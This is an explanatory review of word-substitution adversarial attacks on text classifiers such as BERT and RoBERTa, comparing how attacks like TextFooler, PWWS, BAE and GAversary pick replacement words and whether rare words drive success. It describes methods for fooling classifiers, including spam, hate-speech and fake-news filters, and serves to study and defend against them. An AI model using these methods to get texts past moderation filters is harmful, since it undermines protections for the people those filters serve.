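# Which words fool text classifiers: the properties of successful adversarial word substitutions

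## What a word-substitution attack is and how a word property can be tested

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and ordinary mail. Its developers train it on texts whose class they already know. For each new text, the program gives every class a confidence score, usually a probability, and chooses the class with the highest score.

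A word-substitution attack is a procedure, automatic or human, that swaps words in a text for similar ones until a classifier's decision changes. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-word example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a neural language model from 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. Here "perfect" is the replaced word and "spotless" is the replacement word. The candidate set is the list of words the attack allows in that position. Words differ in how common they are, which class of texts they appear in, and how similar they are to the word they replace. Any of these properties might explain why one synonym changes the decision and another does not.

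People who write spam, abuse or false news have a reason to get their texts past a classifier. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, mention filters for hateful language on social media as a possible target. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, mention spam filters and fake-news detectors. Neither group attacked such a filter. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, did attack a fake-news classifier, also built on BERT, and cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%. They found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real, which is what someone spreading false news would want. The attack also needed about 4,400 test submissions per article and a confidence score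 for each, and the operator of a real filter may allow neither. Knowing which kinds of words fool the filter would help its operator defend it. If rare words fool it, the filter can look out for them; if words typical of the wrong class do, the operator probably needs to change the training texts.

### The formal condition

Write F(X) for the classifier's decision on a text X. For Jin and colleagues, an altered text X′ is a valid adversarial example if

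F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim gives the similarity of two texts as a number between 0 and 1, and ε is a threshold that the experimenter sets. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, put the true class of the text in place of F(X). The two versions agree in practice, since attacks start only from texts that the victim classifies correctly.

The threshold affects the results. When Jin and colleagues dropped their similarity check, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Whether a replacement word succeeds therefore depends on the rules of the attack, and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) includes those rules in its definition of a successful example. The example must fool the model and also meet constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a human reader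 would grow suspicious.

Morris and colleagues break every attack down into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes altered texts, and a search method that picks among them. The last three can all influence the properties of the words involved. A constraint may require the same part of speech, the transformation may take replacements only from a thesaurus, and the search may favour certain words in the original. So if an attack's replacement words share a property, that property may come from the attack's design.

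### A film review under attack

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) give an example of an attack on the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". The attack targeted RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews. The model rated the original review positive with 99.9% confidence.

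Most automatic attacks begin by ranking the words of the text. The usual yardstick is saliency: how much the classifier's confidence in the true class falls when the attacker deletes or masks the word. With Y for the true class and F_Y for the confidence in it, the saliency of a word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

Suppose, with invented figures, that deleting "smart" lowers the confidence from 0.999 to 0.900 and deleting "playful" lowers it to 0.990. Then "smart" has a saliency of 0.099 and "playful" has a saliency of 0.009, so the attack tries to replace "smart" first. If deleting a word is enough to flip the decision, Jin and colleagues also add the increase in the new class's score, which ranks the word higher. They leave out function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

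Next the attack lists the candidates for "smart". It puts each one into the review in turn, discards those that break a constraint and submits the rest to the classifier, with each submission counting as a query. If any candidates flip the decision, Jin and colleagues' algorithm keeps the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the confidence in the true class and moves on to the next word. The attempt fails if there are no words left to replace and the decision has not flipped.

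Two swaps were enough to flip the label on this review. The attack, PWWS, replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative with 56.3% confidence. With only two classes, anything above 50% is enough. No reader would call this the same review. PWWS took its synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus and had no similarity threshold to exclude those for the wrong sense of a word, such as the smell sense of "sweet". The attack dates from 2019 but is still in use. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) runs it, including its saliency score.

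### Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack changes a correct decision into a wrong one. After-attack accuracy is the classifier's accuracy once the attack has tried every correctly classified text, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. One follows from the other:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

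Li and colleagues trained BERT on AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics, and it reached an accuracy of 94.5%. TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, lowered the accuracy to 19.1%, with a success rate of 79.6%. The formula gives an accuracy under attack of 19.3%. The small difference from 19.1% is presumably because Li and colleagues measured the original accuracy on the whole test set but measured the accuracy under attack and the success rate on 1,000 texts from it.

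Both measures depend on the limits placed on the attack. Li and colleagues allowed 50 candidates per word and changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item, or 10% in the much longer IMDb film reviews. They also capped the number of queries at the number of candidates times the number of words, or 2,200 for a 44-word item. BERT's accuracy under attack fell as they enlarged the candidate set and levelled off at about 50 candidates. Two attacks can therefore differ in success simply because their candidate sets differ in size, regardless of the rarity, class or meaning of the words.

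### The properties and how researchers compute them

Word frequency is the number of times a word occurs in the victim's training texts. Studies usually report its natural logarithm, so a word with 1,000 occurrences scores 6.9 and a word with 20 scores 3.0. A difference of 2.3 means that one word is ten times as frequent as the other. A word that never occurs, called an out-of-vocabulary word, has no logarithm, so researchers must assign it a value or leave it out. Mozes and colleagues report averages for replacement words both with and without such words. The count covers only the labelled texts used to train the classifier. Developers had already trained BERT and RoBERTa on large general collections of text, so a word with a low count may still have occurred in that earlier training.

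Class association is how much more common a word is in the training texts of one class than in those of the others. Hauser and colleagues divide the word's occurrences in each class by the total number of words in that class, and note which class has the highest rate. Dividing corrects for differences in class size. For example, a word that occurs 40 times in 4 million words of positive reviews and 30 times in 2 million words of negative ones has a higher count in the positive reviews, but a higher rate in the negative ones (15 per million against 10). Their summary figure is the share of words whose rate is highest in the true class, so a word that is only slightly more common in that class counts as much as one that occurs nowhere else.

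To measure how similar two words are, researchers represent each word by a vector, a long list of numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Ordinary word vectors put "good" close to "bad" because the two appear in similar sentences. Most studies of attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Some studies report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Neither measure can be computed for a pair if either word lacks a vector. In their 2022 study of human attackers, Mozes and colleagues could compute a distance for only 990 of 1,303 pairs.

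Sentence similarity is the same cosine computed on whole texts, with vectors from a sentence encoder, often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. It gives only limited information about any one replacement word because it mostly reflects the share of words changed. Across the text-classification experiments of Jin and colleagues, that share accounted for 94% of the variation in sentence similarity. The score is also less sensitive to changes of meaning in very short texts.

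Part of speech comes from a tagger, a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Attacks use these labels to keep the grammar intact, but some errors get through. Jin and colleagues cite the change from "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", which was possible because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb. Sentiment value comes from a lexicon, a ready-made list of words with positive or negative scores. In the 2022 study, Mozes and colleagues counted how many replaced and replacement words appeared in a sentiment lexicon. Unlike class association, sentiment value does not depend on the training texts, and it is of little use when the classes are news topics.

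A word's flip capability against a victim classifier is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label an attacker can change by putting that one word somewhere in the text.

### Three ways to test a property

The simplest test compares replaced words with their replacements. The researcher computes the property for both words in every pair that an attack produced and compares the averages. For frequency, the replacement words come out rarer, but they would do so even if rarity had no effect on the classifier. A classifier can learn a strong association only for words that occur often enough in its training texts, so salient words tend to be common. A thesaurus lists both common and rare synonyms, so replacing a common word with almost any of its synonyms lowers the frequency. The words, counts and outcomes in this table are made up.

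| Replaced word (count) | Replacement word (count) | Fall in log frequency | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| great (8,000) | grand (400) | 3.0 | yes |
| boring (3,000) | tedious (300) | 2.3 | yes |
| smart (1,000) | astute (20) | 3.9 | yes |
| funny (5,000) | comical (100) | 3.9 | no |
| awful (2,000) | dreadful (200) | 2.3 | no |
| moving (1,500) | stirring (75) | 3.0 | no |

All six replacement words are rarer than the words they replace, by 3.1 log units on average. That average is the same for the swaps that flipped a decision and the swaps that did not, so the size of the drop in frequency does not help predict a flip. Mozes and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data for one automatic attack in their 2022 study, with a drop of 1.4 log units in successful attempts and 1.5 in failed ones.

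Studies often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of their standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. In the table, the mean log frequency is 7.9 for the replaced words and 4.8 for the replacement words, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.95, so d is just over 3. When successful swaps are compared with failed ones on the fall in frequency, d is 0. A large d between replaced and replacement words measures how far apart the two groups are, but gives no information about the classifier's decision, which is not part of the calculation.

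A more telling test compares an attack's choices with random choices from the same candidate set. If the words chosen for their effect on the classifier are no rarer than the random ones, the rarity comes from the candidate set. Two simple attacks in the 2020 study by Mozes and colleagues allow this comparison. Both pick words in a review at random and look up their WordNet synonyms. One then takes a random synonym, while the other takes the synonym with the greatest effect on the classifier's confidence in the true class. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb reviews was 87.3% under the random attack and 41.5% under the selective one, although the selected words were on average no rarer than the random ones.

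The same design works for replaced words. Jin and colleagues removed the saliency ranking from their attack on BERT and changed randomly chosen words instead, keeping the share of changed words and the rest of the procedure the same. After-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on short film reviews and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. This is good evidence that saliency matters to success, at least for this attack and a 2019 BERT model.

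The third test compares successful attempts with failed ones. It comes closest to showing what predicts success, but other differences between the two groups can distort the result. A greedy attack stops at the first flip but works through the whole list when it fails, so failed attempts supply more word pairs per text, many of them for words of low saliency. Some texts are also easier to flip than others. If the classifier was only 55% confident about a text, almost any swap may flip it, regardless of the replacement word's properties. Pooling several attacks can also skew the comparison. One of the five attacks in the 2022 study had no failures in the data, so all its pairs counted as successful, and any property peculiar to that attack's substitutions could be mistaken for a predictor of success.

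For these reasons, a correlation across pooled texts or word pairs is not a controlled test. In the same study, human attackers succeeded more often when the words they replaced were more salient, but the correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in success. The attackers chose the words themselves, and the salient ones may have been easier to replace well or may have appeared in texts that were easier to attack. The properties are also related to one another. Hauser and colleagues warn that analyzing one variable at a time, as their own figures on word similarity and sentence similarity do, ignores how the two depend on each other.

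A controlled test would hold the text and the replaced word fixed, try candidates that match in every property except one, and count how often the classifier's prediction changes. Mozes and colleagues came closer to this by restricting their attacks to replacement words as frequent as the originals. The attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also reduced the number of candidates, and Mozes and colleagues attributed the weakening to this reduction.

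## How existing attacks choose their replacement words

The main word-substitution attacks of 2018 to 2020 differ in where they get candidate words, which checks the candidates must pass, and the order in which they try them. These choices determine much about the replacement words before the victim classifier receives any altered text.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. For each word that it tries to replace, it builds the candidate set in three steps:

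1. It finds the 50 words whose vectors are closest to that of the replaced word, and drops any with a cosine similarity below 0.7.
2. It drops candidates whose part of speech differs from that of the replaced word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those that push the sentence similarity below a threshold.

No step limits how rare a candidate may be. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so the 50 nearest neighbours of a common word will usually include many that appeared seldom or never in the victim's training data. Each word also has one vector for all its senses, so its neighbours are the same in every context. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". They chose 50 neighbours and a threshold of 0.7 by trial. A longer list or a lower threshold would have given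 more varied candidates but texts less similar to the originals.

Many later studies run the version of TextFooler in TextAttack, an open-source toolkit by Morris and colleagues. Its settings differ from those of the 2019 paper. It accepts candidates with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, lets nouns and verbs replace each other, and skips the sentence check on texts shorter than 15 words. On longer texts, it compares each new version with the previous one rather than the original, so several small shifts in meaning can add up. Two studies that report TextFooler results may therefore have used different candidate sets.

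### PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS and tested it on convolutional networks and LSTMs, two kinds of neural network older than BERT. Its candidates are the synonyms that WordNet lists for a word. As *Semantic Stealth* (2024) describes the procedure, PWWS begins by finding the most damaging synonym for every word in the text. With w′ for a synonym of the word w, the damage is

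ΔP(w) = the largest value, over all w′, of F_Y(X) − F_Y(X with w′ in place of w).

It then decides which words to replace first. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives the version of saliency involved, S(w), as the fall in confidence when an out-of-vocabulary word takes the place of w. PWWS multiplies the two quantities, according to the summary in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), so in outline the score is

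score(w) = S(w) × ΔP(w).

The invented saliencies in the film review above were 0.099 for "smart" and 0.009 for "playful". If the best synonym of "smart" lowers the confidence by only 0.02 and the best synonym of "playful" lowers it by 0.40, their scores are about 0.002 and 0.004. PWWS therefore replaces "playful" first, while TextFooler would start with "smart". Which words PWWS replaces thus depends partly on whether WordNet lists a damaging synonym for them.

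The TextAttack implementation of PWWS imports only two constraints, which prevent it from replacing function words or changing the same word twice. PWWS gets its candidates from WordNet, which gives the same synonyms for a word in every context, as *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) points out. It then picks the synonym with the largest effect on the classifier, even if that synonym is rare or belongs to the wrong sense of the word, as with "odoriferous" for "sweet".

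### BERT-Attack and BAE

In 2020 two groups replaced the fixed list of synonyms with a masked language model, such as BERT, which uses the surrounding text to propose words for a blank. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) objected in *BAE* that TextFooler might change "poor" to "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor", where a model that reads the whole sentence could suggest "terrible". Their attack, BAE, masks the word and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers. It then removes those with a different part of speech and those that bring the sentence similarity below 0.8. The rest of the procedure follows TextFooler closely. Other versions of BAE insert extra words, so they are not word-substitution attacks.

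A word can fit the gap without meaning the same as the word it replaces. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that for "the food was good", BERT may propose "bad", which is grammatical but reverses the sentiment. BAE relies on the sentence-similarity threshold to exclude such words, but this is a weak safeguard in a long review, where changing one word barely changes the similarity score.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when BERT predicts replacements. If it masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily propose "dog" as a word close to "cat". For sentiment classifiers, the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. It doesn't check part of speech, because Li and colleagues expect BERT's proposals to be mostly grammatical. They acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words. In one of their examples, replacing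 "highly" with "inordinately" in "I highly recommend it" changed the BERT classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

Using a masked language model to propose replacements probably also affects how rare they are. BERT stores common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. Attacks that fill each position with one stored item, as BAE does, therefore mostly propose words that were common in BERT's general training texts, though these words may still be rare in the victim's training texts. BERT-Attack can also assemble candidates from pieces, but only when the replaced word itself consists of several pieces. When Li and colleagues left such words unchanged, BERT's after-attack accuracy on Yelp reviews rose only from 5.1% to 7.1%, so most of the attack's success came from replacing words that BERT stores whole.

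On IMDb reviews, BERT-Attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, while TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, the version of BAE that replaces words was stronger than TextFooler against a convolutional network on all seven datasets and against an LSTM on six, but weaker against BERT on six of the seven. They suggest that BAE's replacements may barely affect the BERT classifier because it started from the same weights as the model that proposed them. But BERT-Attack also used BERT to attack BERT, and it succeeded. BAE's stricter checks seem at least as likely to explain its weaker results, although the two groups tested on different texts.

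### The genetic attack and SememePSO

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) made early use of counter-fitted embeddings to choose replacement words in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. For each word, their attack takes at most eight neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. A language model then scores how well each one fits the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the best four. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that this filter removes 65% of candidates on average. The attack may change at most 20% of the words in a text.

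The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 altered copies of the text, each with one replacement. In every generation it combines pairs of copies, favouring those that have moved the classifier furthest towards the wrong class, and adds another replacement to each result. It chooses the position at random but gives a higher chance to words with many close neighbours, so the replaced words tend to have many near-synonyms. It does not use saliency directly. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDb reviews against an LSTM. A greedy version that proposed words in the same way succeeded on only 52%, so the search method alone can make a large difference to the success rate.

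*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) presents SememePSO. This attack finds replacement words with HowNet, a database that describes the senses of over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. The search method, particle swarm optimization, keeps 60 altered texts. At each step it moves every text towards the best version of that text so far and the best version of any text, with some random changes.

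Zang and colleagues listed the candidates for "pie" in a sentence about a woman breaking a pie dish. WordNet supplied none. The genetic attack's method gave "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". HowNet gave more than 60 words, among them "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate". These name the same kind of thing as "pie", but few are synonyms of it. Zang and colleagues consider many of them appropriate, and for a sentiment classifier they may be, since swapping one food for another seldom changes a reviewer's opinion. Zang and colleagues also excluded out-of-vocabulary words from all the candidate sets they compared, so none of the successes in their tests depended on a word missing from the victim model's vocabulary.

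| Attack | Candidate source | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 8 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Distance up to 0.5; language model keeps 4; up to 20% of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler (2019) | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity of 0.7; same part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy, by saliency |
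| PWWS (2019) | WordNet synonyms | No function words | Greedy, by saliency times fall in confidence |
| SememePSO (2019) | Words with the same HowNet sememes | Same part of speech; content words only | Particle swarm optimization |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's predictions with the word visible | No function words; no antonyms in sentiment tasks; sentence similarity; cap on words changed | Greedy, by saliency |
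| BAE (2020) | BERT's top 50 predictions with the word masked | Same part of speech; sentence similarity of 0.8 | Greedy, by saliency |

Attacks that draw candidate words from the same source can differ greatly in success. In 2020 Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler and a faster version of the genetic attack on the same BERT classifier for AG News. TextFooler succeeded on 79.5% of the texts and the genetic attack on 18.1%, although both use counter-fitted embeddings. The genetic attack had eight neighbours per word to choose from, some of which a language model removed, while TextFooler had 50. TextFooler also changed 23.5% of the words on average, more than the genetic attack's limit allows.

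### One restaurant review, two attacks

Garg and Ramakrishnan used TextFooler and BAE to attack BERT on the positive review "Our server was great and we had perfect service". TextFooler changed it to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", and BAE changed it to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". BERT classified both versions as negative.

TextFooler replaced "great" and "perfect" with the near-synonyms "tremendous" and "faultless", which are probably rarer in restaurant reviews. It also replaced "had" with "assumed" because it ignored context. The two verbs overlap in some uses, such as having or assuming a responsibility, but "assumed" doesn't make sense with restaurant service. BAE left "had" unchanged and kept the sentence natural. It replaced "great" with "decent", which is probably more familiar than "tremendous" but is much weaker praise.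 A classifier that becomes less positive after that change is responding partly to a real change in meaning.

In a film review from the same set, TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into the ungrammatical "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". "Offers" can be a noun, and the TextAttack setting that lets nouns and verbs replace each other would also allow "citations". BAE changed only "film" to "movie" and "many" to "enough".

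### Removing and loosening the checks

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's sentence-similarity check by running the attack on BERT without it. BERT's after-attack accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 13.6% to 11.2%, a smaller drop than on the shorter film reviews. The attack also changed fewer words, 4.0% instead of 6.1%, and made 884 queries per review instead of 1,134. Average sentence similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.82.

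The individual replacements differed more than these averages suggest. TextFooler replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "spot" when it used the check and with "mise" when it didn't. In a review that called animated faces "very expressive", "expressive" became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. "Mise" and "diction" are odd words in a film review, so the check may reduce the number of out-of-place words as well as keep the meaning closer. Two examples are too few to establish this, and Jin and colleagues did not measure how common the replacement words are.

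They also did not run TextFooler without its part-of-speech check. Comparing TextFooler with BERT-Attack, which has no such check, would not isolate the check's effect because the two attacks also get their candidate words from different sources.

Li and colleagues varied the number of BERT predictions that BERT-Attack used as candidates for each word. With more candidates, the attack succeeded more often, while sentence similarity fell by less than 2%. When they dropped the candidates to which BERT assigned low probability, after-attack accuracy on IMDb rose only from 11.4% to 12.4%, so the attack depended little on those candidates. They also tested the order of replacement, on a task in which BERT predicts whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's after-attack accuracy was 7.9% when the attack began with the most salient words, 20.2% with a random order and 27.2% when it began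 with the least salient.

Zang and colleagues kept the search method the same and changed the source of candidates. With particle swarm optimization against BERT on SST-2, the attack success rate was 74.4% with the genetic attack's candidates, 80.9% with WordNet synonyms and 91.2% with HowNet. HowNet supplied about 11 candidates per word and the other two sources about three each, so the size of the set may explain much of the gain. The other two sources are easier to compare because their sets were almost equally large. WordNet did better against BERT, but against an LSTM the difference was only 79.2% to 78.5%. Zang and colleagues also loosened the genetic attack's distance and language-model limits. The genetic attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but human judges accepted fewer of the resulting texts as valid.

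### GAversary, an evolutionary attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) returns to genetic algorithms with an attack called GAversary. The attack stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacement words. A new text inherits each replacement from its two parents with a probability of one half. The attack then picks a random word that isn't a function word and adds or updates its replacement.

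The attack by Singh and colleagues finds candidates by masking the chosen word and estimating a vector for the missing word from up to four words on either side. It takes the words with the closest vectors in a counter-fitted embedding and keeps the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong class. Singh and colleagues set no part-of-speech or similarity constraint and no limit on the number of changed words. They give the population size as 60 texts in their description and 20 in their list of settings.

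They compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack by Jin Yong Yoo and Yanjun Qi that also takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings but uses the victim's gradients to rank the words. The victims were a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, each trained on short film reviews and on AG News. GAversary reduced accuracy the most in all six cases. It lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, so it succeeded on 77% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 57% for BAE and 29% for A2T. Its success rate on film reviews was over 90% against the convolutional network and the LSTM. All three attacks had much lower success rates on AG News, where the rates against BERT were 23% for GAversary, 14% for BAE and 13% for A2T.

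The comparison favours GAversary, since BAE has to pass checks that GAversary lacks. GAversary also changed more words, about 21% in the film reviews against 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T. On those reviews, it queried BERT twice as often as BAE did and more than seven times as often as A2T. Older attacks would have been harder to beat. In the 2020 tests by Morris and colleagues, which used BERT models from the same toolkit, TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of short film reviews and 79.5% of AG News items. The samples may differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap on AG News.

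GAversary's typical replacements include "emphatic" for "powerful", "ultimate" for "final" and "nebulous" for "unclear". Singh and colleagues describe its changes as generally subtler than those of the other two attacks, but not all of them are. It changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping" and "figures", meaning people, to "numerals". It also often replaced "the" with "per", although it is supposed to leave function words alone. All three attacks handled names poorly, replacing Melbourne with other Australian cities.

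Most of these words look like neighbours of the replaced word rather than words suggested by the context. "Numerals" is close to "figures" in one sense but does not fit the sentence. A2T, which looks up neighbours of the word itself, also chose "emphatic" for "powerful" in the same review. The candidate sets may therefore be closer to TextFooler's than the description of the masking step implies. "Nebulous" and "emphatic" are probably rarer than the words they replaced, and nothing in GAversary's design favours common words, but Singh and colleagues did not report word frequencies.

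## Word frequency: attacks on film-review classifiers

Replacement words such as "odoriferous" are clearly less common than the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues measured the difference in a 2020 study, which later papers usually cite by its 2021 conference date. They ran four attacks on classifiers trained on IMDb and SST-2: PWWS, the genetic attack, and the two simple attacks that replace randomly chosen words. Of these two, RANDOM uses any WordNet synonym, while PRIORITIZED uses the most damaging one.

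The attacks targeted RoBERTa, a convolutional network and an LSTM. Before the attacks, RoBERTa classified 93.4% of the IMDb test reviews and 94.9% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly, and the two older networks had accuracies between 83% and 86%. The attacks ran on 2,000 IMDb reviews and all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences. Every attack except PWWS could change at most 20% of the words in a text.

### How much rarer the replacement words are

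The table gives the results for RoBERTa. The frequencies are mean natural logarithms.

| Dataset | Attack | Replaced words | Replacement words | Times rarer | Cohen's d | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RANDOM | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 1.6 | 87.3% |
| IMDb | PRIORITIZED | 7.6 | 3.6 | 55 | 1.5 | 41.5% |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 1.3 | 47.7% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 1.0 | 41.0% |
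| SST-2 | RANDOM | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 1.4 | 87.2% |
| SST-2 | PRIORITIZED | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 1.3 | 68.9% |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 12 | 1.2 | 40.8% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7 | 0.9 | 57.4% |

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a difference in logarithms gives a ratio. For PWWS on IMDb the difference is 6.9 − 4.4 = 2.5, so a typical replaced word occurred about 12 times as often in the training reviews as a typical replacement word (about 1,000 times compared with about 80). Every Cohen's d in the table counts as large. The attacks on the convolutional network and the LSTM gave similar or larger gaps.

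### Words that never occurred in training

Mozes and colleagues do not state what log frequency they gave to out-of-vocabulary words, but their worked examples show 0.00 above such words, including "undecomposed", which PWWS substituted for "good". Since 0 is the logarithm of 1, these words count in the averages as if they had occurred once. The published means and standard deviations also fit a value of 0.

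If out-of-vocabulary words count as 0, we can calculate their share from the averages with and without them. For RANDOM on IMDb, these averages are 3.4 and 4.4, so the share is 1 − 3.4/4.4, or about 23%. For PWWS, it is about 12%. On SST-2, whose training texts are short, the shares rise to nearly half for RANDOM and a little over a quarter for PWWS.

Leaving out replacement words that don't occur in the training texts makes little difference on IMDb, where d for PWWS falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. On SST-2, it falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for PWWS and from 1.4 to 0.6 for RANDOM. Much of the large gap on SST-2 therefore comes from these unseen words, and the other replacements are only moderately rarer than the words they replace.

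### RANDOM as a test of rarity

On IMDb, RANDOM lowered word frequency the most but fooled RoBERTa the least often. Its replacement words were about 67 times rarer than the originals, yet RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 87.3%, a success rate of about 7%. PWWS succeeded on about 56% of the reviews with words only 12 times rarer. Using rare synonyms is therefore not enough to fool RoBERTa reliably.

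RANDOM and PRIORITIZED differ only in how they pick the synonym, whereas PWWS also chooses which words to replace. The next table extends the comparison of RANDOM and PRIORITIZED to all three classifiers and both datasets, counting only replacement words that occur in the training texts.

| Victim and dataset | RANDOM: log frequency | PRIORITIZED: log frequency | RANDOM: accuracy after attack | PRIORITIZED: accuracy after attack |
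|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 4.4 | 4.4 | 87.3% | 41.5% |
| Convolutional network, IMDb | 4.4 | 3.9 | 73.0% | 14.0% |
| LSTM, IMDb | 4.4 | 3.2 | 64.7% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 87.2% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional network, SST-2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 71.8% | 50.3% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 73.4% | 48.5% |

The damaging synonyms are exactly as common as the random ones against RoBERTa, but about three times rarer against the LSTM on IMDb. The convolutional network shows a smaller difference in the same direction. So rarity seems to help attacks on the two older networks, but there is no sign that it helps against RoBERTa. Random synonyms alone fooled the LSTM on about 22% of the IMDb reviews it had classified correctly, three times the rate for RoBERTa.

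However, PRIORITIZED picks out-of-vocabulary words less often than chance would when it attacks the LSTM on SST-2. By the same calculation as before, they make up about a third of its replacement words but nearly half of RANDOM's. The network may treat a word as strongly negative if it occurs only three times in the training data, all in negative reviews, while it may have little information about a word that never occurs there. That would explain the pattern, but Mozes and colleagues did not test it.

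These comparisons are limited because most of the synonyms available for a common word are rare, so the attacks had few common replacements. A wider range of frequencies might show a difference that these averages do not.

Rare synonyms also tend to differ from the original word in meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in successful attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, using software to identify the sense of each replaced word. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms for that sense, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. A rare word like "odoriferous" may therefore flip a decision because it changes the review's meaning. But RANDOM draws on the same WordNet lists and usually fails, so a wrong sense, like a low frequency, is not enough to fool a classifier.

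### Attacks limited to equally common words

The preliminary trial, which allowed only equally frequent replacement words, does not settle whether attacks need rare ones. Mozes and colleagues do not report how much weaker the attacks became. The restriction also left the attacks with fewer candidates, because a word as common as "good" has very few synonyms that occur equally often.

A fairer test would compare the equal-frequency attack with one that has no frequency rule but whose candidate sets are cut at random to the same size. If the equal-frequency attack did worse, rare words would have an advantage of their own, but if both did equally badly, the shorter lists would explain the loss. Mozes and colleagues left further work on this for later. In their 2022 study of human attackers, they found that people's successful replacements lowered word frequency less than those of the automatic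 attacks.

### Why a classifier might learn rare words badly

A neural network that learns word vectors adjusts a word's vector only when the word occurs in a training text. Over 1,000 occurrences, the adjustments average out the quirks of individual texts, but a word that occurs only twice gets very few adjustments, from texts that may be unusual.

*FRAGE* (2018) adds another explanation. In vectors learned on several tasks, common and rare words occupied different regions of the space, which made the vectors less useful, especially those of rare words. If a classifier's vectors have this flaw, "sweet" and a rare synonym can lie far apart, so swapping them changes the network's input much more than it changes the meaning.

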